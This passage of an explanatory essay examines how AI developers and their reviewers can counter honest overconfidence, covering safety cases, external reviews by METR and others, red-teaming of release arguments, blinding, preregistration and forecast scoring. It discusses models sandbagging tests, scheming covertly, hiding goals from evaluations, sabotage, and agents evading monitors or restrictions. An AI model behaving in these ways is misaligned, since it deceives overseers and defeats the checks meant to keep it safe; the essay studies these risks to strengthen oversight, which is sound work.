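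Each side had something to gain from its version. Apollo could put pressure on OpenAI by complaining before the talks had finished, and OpenAI needed to defend a programme it had promoted as evidence of its openness. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Meinke's complaint was at least in the spirit of that right. Without the complaint, outsiders might have learned of the narrower scope only from the final report, if at all.

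OpenAI may have acted in good faith. If its researchers sincerely thought that one part of training carried nearly all the risk, they would see a narrow assessment as a sensible use of six people's time. An overconfident company shouldn't have the last word on scope, because it will direct assessors towards the risks it already takes seriously.

### Does daily contact change an assessor's mind?

Other industries have used resident inspectors for years. Charnock and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and that a federal bank regulator keeps a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. To keep inspectors from becoming too close to the companies they oversee, nuclear and banking rules require them either to rotate or to wait before taking a job with one of those companies. Some senior bank examiners must wait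 a year.

These rules show that legislators and regulators took the danger seriously, but not how often inspectors adopt a company's view or how well rotation prevents it. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. A nuclear or meat inspector can hold a company to detailed rules that somebody else wrote. An AI assessor has few such rules, and so has more room to drift towards the opinions of the company staff they work beside.

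The experiments on auditors don't settle the question either, but even honest staff probably influence an assessor somewhat. An assessor learns from employees which alerts are routine, which tests are unreliable and which old worries came to nothing. Most of this will be true, and the assessor needs it to do the job. But an outsider who accepts all of it will see the system much as the staff do. After several years, the assessor may take for granted the things Vaughan hoped visiting regulators would notice.

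In some cases, assessors may have shared the company's outlook before the assessment began. Apollo had already done research with OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, was a founding member of Apollo, according to Korbak and colleagues. Such ties help assessors understand what they are looking at, but they also mean that rotating staff within the same few organisations might replace one assessor with another who makes the same assumptions.

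Short visits avoid much of this influence, but they leave assessors little time to understand complicated systems. Charnock et al. prefer a continuous presence, with periodic review of the findings by colleagues who are not embedded at the company. These reviewers would need to see the evidence as well as the conclusions, but strict confidentiality rules could prevent that.

Assessors could also check whether their own standards have drifted. In their first two weeks, they could list every practice that seemed odd or departed from the company's written rules, and leave a copy with someone outside the company or, if the list is confidential, with the company's board. Six months later, a colleague who had never worked there could ask what had happened to each item. Some would have turned out to be harmless, and the assessors should be able to point to the test or document that convinced them.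 If they had dropped an item without such evidence, they had probably just got used to it.

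## How can a red team test a belief instead of a system?

Most red teams in AI attack a system. They try to make a model give dangerous instructions, or to break out of its sandbox. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company had its strongest models attack the boundaries of its own training environment.

A red team can also attack the argument for releasing a model, rather than the model itself. It assumes that the company's evidence is accurate and looks for ways the conclusion could still be false. Suppose a company reports that 50 skilled attackers failed to get instructions for a nerve agent out of its model. The red team would ask how long the attackers had, what tools they used, and why their failure shows that none of the model's millions of users will succeed. This helps guard against honest error because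 it tests something the staff believe.

### Disagreement on request

The simplest way to test a belief is to tell someone inside the company to argue against it. In a laboratory study published in 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for small groups to solve a business problem. Some groups worked towards consensus. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members wrote a plan and listed its assumptions, and the other half criticised both. The remaining groups used dialectical inquiry, in which the second half also had to build a rival plan on opposite assumptions.

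Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy above those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, perhaps because people have to find an assumption before they can reverse it. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to work together again. A company that asked staff which procedure they liked would probably choose the one the judges rated lowest.

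The judges rated written plans that nobody carried out, so the experiment shows that experts judged the reasoning to be better, but not that it led to better results.

In two experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether it matters that a devil's advocate is only playing a part. They compared people who seemed to hold the minority view they argued for with people openly assigned to argue for one. In the first experiment, the assigned critic led listeners to think of more arguments for what they already believed, while the genuine dissenter led them to think about both sides. In the second, genuine dissent led to more and better ideas than any of three versions of devil's advocacy. In one of those versions, the group knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, so the role itself seems to weaken the effect.

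If that is right, a devil's advocate could make an overconfident team more confident, because the team hears the objections, answers them and feels that it has considered the other side. But Nemeth and her colleagues measured thoughts and ideas, and a group with many original thoughts can still make the wrong decision.

In 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ran an experiment that did have a right answer. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, and gave each member different information, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began by disagreeing did better, even when no member had initially favoured the best candidate.

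A dissenter can therefore be useful even when wrong. Someone who worries about the wrong danger may still prompt an engineer to mention a test result that matters. But Schulz-Hardt's groups already had all the facts they needed between them. If nobody at an AI company has run the test that would reveal a problem, its staff can't learn the result by arguing.

### Premortems

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method to make it easier for people to voice doubts about a plan their colleagues liked. Before OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026, someone could have told the team to suppose that the agents had got back onto the internet within a day, and to explain how.

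Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989) found that people explained an event more fully when they treated it as certain, whether it was in the past or the future. They did not check the explanations against what later happened. Their research therefore does not support the claim Klein based on it in Harvard Business Review in 2007, that this kind of imagining makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

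Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem directly in 2010 by having 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic, using either a premortem or one of several alternatives, such as listing pros and cons. Confidence in the plan fell most after the premortem. That is encouraging if people were overconfident, but nobody knew whether the plan would have worked, and a method that lowered confidence in every plan would have produced the same result. Premortems take little enough effort to be worth using anyway. They produce a list of things to check, and any improvement in the decision comes from checking them.

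### Building a safety case and breaking it

A red team needs an argument to attack, but a company's reasons for a release may be scattered across meetings and messages. A safety case collects them in one place. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

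The writer starts with a top-level claim, which should specify the system, where people will use it, and how much risk is acceptable. The writer then divides that claim into smaller ones that would together establish it. Each smaller claim needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example that attached evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument linking the two.

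The reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are possible facts that would invalidate a step in the argument if they were true. For example, the reviewer might examine the claim that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, which is based on the model's low score on a test of laboratory knowledge.

| Part of the step | A possible defeater |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The model recognised the test and answered badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging |
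| Argument | Novices mostly fail because they can't work out what went wrong in an experiment, and the test has no questions about that |
| Claim | In a trial, novices who used the model succeeded more often than those who didn't |

A sincere company will probably miss defeaters of the argument, which are reasons the evidence may not support the claim, more often than other kinds. Its staff have checked the evidence and would notice a trial that contradicted the claim, but they may never have written down why a knowledge test should predict a novice's success. Finding a defeater doesn't prove the claim false. The company can collect more evidence, narrow the claim, or accept the remaining doubt and explain why it is tolerable.

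In other industries, this work begins with a list of hazards while engineers are still designing the system, and continues until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model. They compare this with aerospace, where an engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and passing the final tests is only part of the case. By the time a model is finished, a company has also spent a lot of money on it and has more reason to hope the safety case succeeds.

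### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. The aerospace company BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and the defence technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official investigation, the Nimrod Review (2009). The Review found that fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct beside one of the tanks. The safety case was supposed to identify such dangers, and the Review concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

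According to Haddon-Cave, most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became paperwork documenting what they thought they already knew. An analyst who starts with that belief treats a fuel pipe near a hot duct as an item to classify, and the easiest explanation for why it has never caused a fire is that it can't. The hazard had been part of the aircraft's design for decades, so the years of safe flying showed only that fires were rare.

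The failure involved deliberate concealment as well as honest complacency. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, and the Review found that its representatives deliberately hid the scale of this from the customer. A simple check against deception would have exposed the unfinished work, since anyone who read the hazard log could have counted the open entries. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading BAE's reports, so its formal independence added almost nothing. An independent reviewer who shares the belief that a system is safe may see little reason to read the documents closely.

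### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the format is part of the problem. Someone asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to interpret unclear evidence the same way. This is confirmation bias, and honest people are prone to it too. Leveson proposes asking the analyst to show how the system could be unsafe instead.

Haddon-Cave had a similar worry and recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence, among others, considered and rejected the idea, and they object to AI researchers reviving it as a supplement to safety cases. They blame bad practice for the failures that Leveson attributes to the safety case format. Safety engineers call a document that merely confirms what its writers thought "paper safety" and regard it as a misuse of the method. Feakins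 and colleagues also discuss Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who argues that safety cases harm how developers think and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

Leveson is probably right about the person writing the case, because Kunda's experiments found the same bias in people with much less at stake. But developers still have reason to write safety cases. Even a biased written argument gives a critic something definite to attack, and an overconfident company that writes nothing down is harder to correct. Someone other than the writer should judge the case, starting from Leveson's question.

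### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

One group of outside reviewers did start from Leveson's question in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). They set out to show that a Google DeepMind model was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of the people who had argued that it was. Six of them worked about one day a week for three months. They recorded their views of the risks separately before discussing them, so that they would not simply adopt each other's or DeepMind's.

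DeepMind's safety case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way, in two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and would also need a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

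Most of DeepMind's experiments supported the second step, but the reviewers' main criticism was of the first. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues found no worked examples or formal analysis behind this and called it an intuitive analogy. If the analogy is wrong, a model could cause severe harm without great stealth, and even a perfect test of stealth would not show that the model was safe.

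They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got past ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide it.

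Both examples were accidents, so they don't show how often people would miss a deliberate attack. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as a financial threshold for severe harm. But CrowdStrike's update passed that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. One good counter-example is enough to show that DeepMind needed evidence for its first step.

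In the second step, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging or specified whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory.

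Barrett and colleagues do not report that the review changed the safety case or any decision. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the work began and could comment on a draft at the end. The review appeared in April 2026, about ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment. If it was only a research exercise, some of their complaints about missing engineering documents are a little unfair. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning more clearly than most developers do, which allowed outsiders to find the weak step.

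### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has seen Anthropic's reasoning more closely, because it could ask the company questions and read unpublished material. In October 2025 it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, about the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had called that risk "very low but not negligible", and it used the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

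METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates 15 claims about Opus 4.6. METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind seven of them, yet it agreed or mostly agreed with 14, including the overall conclusion.

METR was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Models can often tell that a test is artificial, and Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in minor ways that the tests missed. Anthropic also argued that its tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals, and METR agreed. But that result is reassuring only if the tests would have found such goals in a model that had them.

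Anthropic's private answers changed some of METR's criticisms. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, and told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of them. Staff had done a basic check of those by hand, so METR downgraded its objection. Anthropic also admitted that an experiment on covert sabotage was flawed and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR then worried slightly less about that result and slightly more about undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

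The report also changed, but the conclusion stayed the same. METR (2026) reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to publish a revision similar to the second.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, which relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. In the original version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that, on this evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with it.

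The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 percent, they would all have given the most reassuring answer. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people write any number.

Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording was also leading. Employees read in its title and introduction that their answers would help to rule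 the threshold in or out, and the key table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR also disputed Anthropic's assumption that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. A better survey would not have corrected this assumption. If AI carried out all the experiments and humans only chose the direction, research would not be fully automated, but progress might still speed up enormously.

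Even so, METR accepted that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. That public use resembles the safe landings NASA relied on, but it is better evidence because many users would have liked the model to do their research for them, and success would have been hard to miss. METR also took some comfort from weeks of public use when assessing the risk of sabotage, but that evidence is weaker because a model that was good at sabotage might leave nothing to report.

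METR withdrew two objections in an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. The review could not have affected the release of Opus 4.6, because it formally began on 6 March, after the model was public. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It did not do so or remove anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow the company only to make redactions.

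METR's pattern of finding Anthropic's arguments weak but accepting its conclusions could mean that Anthropic's staff know more than they manage to write down, or that reviewers find it easier to criticise a company's reasoning than to reject its conclusion. METR made it easier to judge between these explanations by describing the outside evidence that had persuaded it, and saying that without this evidence it would probably have rated some of the problems as critical. Such reviews are not routine, however. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

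### OpenAI's dissent reports

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning goes ahead. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

OpenAI's training safety guidelines include a form of assigned dissent. Bu reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that a different team member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and independently estimating the risk. The training team must reply before senior leaders review the case. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

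A written objection avoids one weakness of a devil's advocate in a meeting, because it stays on file and the team can't dodge it by changing the subject. Asking for a separate estimate also helps, since the dissenter must commit to a number as well as raise doubts. But the dissenter is still a colleague who was assigned to disagree. If Nemeth's results carry over, the training team may treat the report as something to get past and end up more confident than it began. OpenAI could reduce this risk by first asking who already has doubts about the run and giving one of them the job. If nobody does, an outsider would be better than a volunteer who has to invent doubts.

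But people with real doubts may hesitate to take the job. Jasmine Wang, one of the safety employees OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had co-led its safety-case programme, according to Korbak and colleagues.

Some evidence suggests that objections can change OpenAI's decisions. The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage, reports that the company scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns that researchers had raised. This would be a larger effect than any outside review of DeepMind or Anthropic has had, though the summary doesn't connect the cancellation with a dissent report. By late October, OpenAI was also describing how it had resumed frontier training with stronger defences after the Hugging Face break-in. The dissent report for that restart, and the training team's reply, would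 show outsiders whether anyone had challenged the belief that the new defences were enough.

### A worked review

Suppose a developer wants to release an agent that can work on a customer's project for up to a week. The company is invented, all its figures are accurate and everyone there is sincere. It argues that a serious incident is very unlikely, for three reasons:

1. In 600 test tasks, the agent never tried to get round a restriction.
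2. An automated monitor caught 95 of 100 attempts that staff had staged.
3. Staff will stop any agent that the monitor flags before it does serious harm.

A reviewer might start with the arithmetic. If the agent tried to get round a restriction in 0.5 percent of tasks, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no attempts in 600, so the tests can't confidently rule out a rate that high. If customers ran 200,000 tasks a month, that rate would mean 1,000 attempts a month, and a monitor that missed 5 percent of them would miss 50. The company needs either more evidence or a reason to think that most successful attempts would be harmless.

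The second reason is open to doubt because the people who staged the attempts work with the people who built the monitor, and may have staged the kinds of attempt it was designed to catch. The third reason depends on staff recognising a real alert, which OpenAI's on-call staff failed to do in June 2026. But a good statistician or security engineer inside the company could have raised any of these points.

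The argument depends on an unstated assumption that a task lasting a week is like a series of short ones. This is the assumption an insider would be least likely to question. All 600 test tasks took less than an hour, because the company designed its tests for earlier models that could not work for longer. Staff have no decision to reconsider, because nobody decided to leave out long tasks. The same tests were used to support every previous release, and staff count "tasks" without mentioning their length.

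If the agent looked for a way round its restrictions only after being stuck for ten hours, hour-long tests would find no attempts, whether the company ran 600 of them or 60,000. A safe agent would produce the same result, so it would not show whether the agent was safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

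The reviewer could ask the invented company to do 50 week-long runs, some with impossible tasks, and to write down beforehand which results would stop the release. A single attempt to get around a restriction would disprove the first step of the argument. If there were no attempts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 6 percent of runs. That result would justify a trial with a few closely watched customers, but not 200,000 tasks a month.

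## Which decision procedures reduce honest overconfidence?

A red team can find an assumption that everyone inside a company has missed, but only if someone on the team thinks of the right question. Decision procedures, which are rules for how people reach a judgement, are less demanding to use. An overseer can require them for every release without knowing what the staff have got wrong. Telling people to be objective does little, so useful procedures change what people do when they weigh evidence.

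### Taking the outside view

*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) includes a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked to tell about his own work. He had joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40 percent had given up and the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took another eight years. The expert had known about the other teams when he made his own optimistic guess, but had not thought to use that knowledge.

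Kahneman and Dan Lovallo use the term "inside view" for a forecast based on the details of the plan at hand. It tends to be too optimistic because a project can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list. The outside view is a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out. It allows for unforeseen problems because the past cases ran into them too.

Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a method called reference class forecasting:

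1. Choose a group of similar past projects, large enough for statistics.
2. Find out how far each one exceeded its estimate.
3. Adjust the new estimate to match that record, and depart from the record only if there is good evidence that the new project is riskier or safer than the others.

The method's first practical use was in 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), planners had estimated the cost at £320 million. Past overruns implied that they needed a budget of £400 million to limit the chance of exceeding it to 20 percent.

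The British Treasury uses a simpler version for public projects. Its *Optimism Bias* lists percentages, called uplifts, for planners to add to their estimates. The starting uplift for construction costs is 24 percent for a standard building, 66 percent for unusual civil engineering, and 200 percent for a group that includes new software and "leading edge" projects. These figures are the average overruns of past projects at the same stage, so a project can easily exceed them, although the Treasury calls them upper bounds.

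HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an unusual civil engineering project with an estimated cost of £100 million. Planners add an uplift of 66 percent, for a total of £166 million. They then spend £10 million to remove a risk that would have cost £30 million. This raises the basic estimate to £110 million and lowers the uplift from £66 million to £36 million, for a new total of £146 million. The Treasury's guidance calls for independent verification that planners have dealt with a risk before they reduce the uplift, so the burden of proof falls on whoever thinks the project will do better than most.

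The argument for uplifts is stronger than the evidence that they improve forecasts. Flyvbjerg reports that reference class forecasting is more accurate than conventional methods, but he developed it, so his report isn't independent evidence. Adding the average past overrun should correct the average error if new projects resemble old ones. It can't identify which projects will overrun, and builders may spend a bigger budget because they have it. Edinburgh's tram, which opened in 2014, covered most of the planned route and cost £776 million, nearly twice the adjusted figure. The comparison is rough because prices had risen for ten years and the city had combined the line with another, but the case does little to support the method.

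A forecasting tournament offers some indirect evidence from outside construction. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes training that taught people, among other techniques, to look up how often similar events had happened. Such training had improved accuracy in earlier seasons, but in the season the paper covers, the combined forecasts of trained and untrained groups were about equally good.

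An overseer could require an AI developer to correct its estimates for its past errors. Suppose a new model scores 48 percent on a test of hacking ability, and the company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards at 60 percent. For each of its last ten models, the company compares the score it reported before release with the best score anyone got from that model in the six months after. The gaps were 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13, 18 and 24 percentage points. Eight of the ten were 13 points or less. A company willing to accept a 20 percent chance of underestimating the model should therefore add 13 points, which raises the estimate to 61 percent, just over the threshold.

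The company could choose past cases that favor it, so someone else should approve the list. The company should also have to explain any gap between its own estimate and the adjusted one. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) sets the same standard for builders: an unbiased inside estimate should either match the outside view or come with clear evidence for the difference.

It is not clear that any frontier developer makes such a correction in 2026. Until 2024, Anthropic required a fixed margin between a model's tested ability and the next threshold, which served a similar purpose.

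### Blinding the assessors

Blinded assessors in a clinical trial may badly want the treatment to work, but they can't favour it because they don't know which patients received it.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, measured how much blinding matters by comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials. For yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had improved, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36 percent on average, measured as an odds ratio. The margin of error is wide, at roughly 4 to 57 percent.

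The unblinded assessors misjudged a median of only 3 percent of patients per trial, but errors this rare can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose 100 patients get a drug and 100 don't. A blinded assessor finds that 15 of the treated patients and 20 of the others got worse. An unblinded assessor who believes in the drug judges three borderline cases in each group differently and counts 12 and 23. The assessors agree about 97 percent of the patients, but the odds ratio (the odds of getting worse with the drug divided by the odds without it) falls from 0.71 to 0.46, a drop of 35 percent. An AI company that checked its graders only by how often they agreed could miss a bias of this size.

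Comparisons between trials are less clear. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combines four sets of these comparisons and finds almost no average difference between trials with blinded and unblinded assessors, though it mixes objective outcomes with subjective ones. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the evidence from comparisons within trials as moderately certain and the evidence between trials as less certain. Trials differ in many other ways that could hide the effect of blinding. But comparisons within trials may overstate the usual effect, because researchers may be most likely to pay for both blinded and unblinded assessors when they already expect bias.

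For AI safety, the most relevant trials are those that looked for harm. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that blinding the assessors made no difference to estimates of a drug's harms. Blinding the patients did seem to matter, since in one analysis the estimates were about a third lower in trials where patients knew what they were taking. This may be because a patient has to notice a symptom and mention it before an assessor can count it. Blinding the people who grade an AI model's test results would likewise do nothing about a problem that staff had noticed and dismissed.

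An overseer could require that graders not know which model produced a transcript or which score would trigger stronger safeguards. The developer would mix the new model's transcripts with those of older models and add some known failures to measure how many the graders miss. Graders might still recognise a new model by its style, and the executives who approve a release will always know which model they are approving. But executives could decide whether a test is sound before they see its result, which would prevent them from finding flaws only in tests with alarming results.

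Anthropic did almost the opposite in its survey about Claude Opus 4.6, going back only to the five employees who had not given the most reassuring answer. It has, however, used blinding to test its auditing methods. In 2025 it trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. That is a good use of blinding, but it is not a condition for releasing a model. Medicine has also been slow to adopt blinding, as *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* found.

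### Deciding beforehand what counts as failure

People who choose how to analyse a test after seeing the results can find a reassuring analysis without cheating. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of looking safe under any one analysis. If a team can choose among five independent analyses, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will make the model look safe. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 10 percent.

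Medical research again provides some of the best evidence. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin published a study of 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register their main outcome in advance. Ordinary care also improved over those decades, leaving less room for new treatments to help, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

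An AI developer would have to give an outsider a dated plan before the final tests begin. The plan would list the tests, the number of runs, and the results that would stop the release. Fixing the number of runs matters because a team that stops testing when the results look good will stop too early. Staff could still run extra tests if the model did something unexpected. Those tests could add a reason to stop the release, but could not cancel a failure unless the outsider agreed.

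An advance plan doesn't help if it contains the wrong test, and a fixed threshold creates pressure to find that a model falls below it. A plan can also become outdated when a model has abilities nobody predicted.

Developers already make some advance commitments, such as capability thresholds, but the company that sets a threshold can also reinterpret or revise it, as Anthropic has done with its threshold for AI research. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts is clearer because it sets an action and a deadline, which leaves little room to argue about either during an incident.

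### Scoring forecasts

A developer can also ask its staff to predict test results and then score their predictions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose two employees forecast whether each of ten models will fail a safety test. One gives every model a 5 percent chance of failing, the other gives every model 40 percent, and three models fail. Their average scores are about 0.27 and 0.22, respectively.

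| | Forecast of 5 percent | Forecast of 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Score when a model fails | (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025 | (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36 |
| Score when a model passes | (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0025 | (0 − 0.40)² = 0.16 |
| Average over ten models | 0.2725 | 0.22 |

The confident employee leaned the right way seven times out of ten but still did worse than the 0.25 that someone would have averaged by saying 50 percent every time. The score penalises people heavily for being nearly certain and wrong. It also gives them no reason to exaggerate or hedge, because they can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Ten tests are too few to settle who is better, though. If only one model in ten fails in the long run, the confident employee will have the better score.

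Chang and colleagues tested whether being scored makes people more accurate. Over ten months, 1,850 volunteers answered up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to be judged on accuracy alone, on the quality of their reasoning, or on both. The combined forecasts of the people judged on accuracy averaged 0.14 on the scale used here, against 0.165 for those judged on reasoning. A group judged on neither scored about 0.21, but the researchers had recruited it separately, so that comparison is less reliable.

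People can game a scoring system. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how managers at the food company Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. An AI developer could improve its average score by asking its staff many easy questions, so an outsider should choose some of them. A good forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. If an engineer predicts that a sandbox will leak and the company repairs it, the engineer's score falls. The company can avoid this by asking what will happen if it changes nothing, and scoring the answer only if it changes nothing.

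An overseer could require several named employees and at least one outsider to record their forecasts before each major test, and could publish their scores every year. The risk estimates in OpenAI's dissent reports are a small step towards this, but nobody can score an estimate unless it refers to something observable. Anthropic and OpenAI publish a good deal about their safety tests, but there is little public sign that they score their staff's predictions.

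### Making people explain themselves

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on what happens when people must justify their judgements. Accountability helped mainly when people had to explain how they reached a judgement, knew this before they decided, and did not know what their audience thought.

An earlier experiment suggests why these conditions matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on the death penalty, nuclear weapons and two other disputed subjects. Some expected to defend their views to a liberal, some to a conservative, and some to a person whose opinions they did not know. Others answered anonymously. People who knew their listener's politics shifted their views towards the listener's, while those who did not know thought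 in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. But when accountable people had to state a position first, they spent most of their effort defending it.

An engineer who explains a release decision to an executive who wants to launch knows what the listener favors, much like someone talking to a known liberal or conservative. An engineer who explains it to investigators after an accident already has a position to defend. Neither arrangement gives the engineer much reason to look for mistakes before the release.

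Accountability can also make judgement worse. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked students to predict another student's grades from how many hours he studied. Students made less extreme predictions when they also read irrelevant facts, such as how often he played tennis, and these facts had more effect on students who expected to justify their predictions. Those students tried harder to use all the information but were no better at telling which of it mattered. A conscientious reviewer of a 200-page safety case could likewise give too little weight to one alarming result among pages of harmless detail. Reviewers could guard against this by first listing the few results that would change their decision.

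*Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* examined whether people judge someone's character more kindly when that person's actions benefit them. Holding people accountable for either their reasoning or the outcome did not reduce this bias. Overseers should not assume that an obligation to explain will overcome a financial interest, although judging a stranger's character differs greatly from judging a model.

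The forecasting tournament also complicates the advice to judge people on their reasoning, since those judged on accuracy made better forecasts. But those judged on reasoning wrote explanations that helped others more. Both methods are useful to an AI developer, which can score predictions about next month's tests but has to rely on the quality of the reasoning when dangers may not appear for years.

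An overseer could require the staff responsible for a release to explain their reasoning to an outside panel before any executive approves the release. The overseer would draw the panel at random from a larger pool and reveal its members only at the meeting. Keeping the panelists' views unknown to the staff would be difficult. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock observed that political leaders spend a lot of time with pollsters to learn what the public thinks. AI developers could more easily learn what their reviewers think, because few people are qualified to review them and many of those people publish their opinions.

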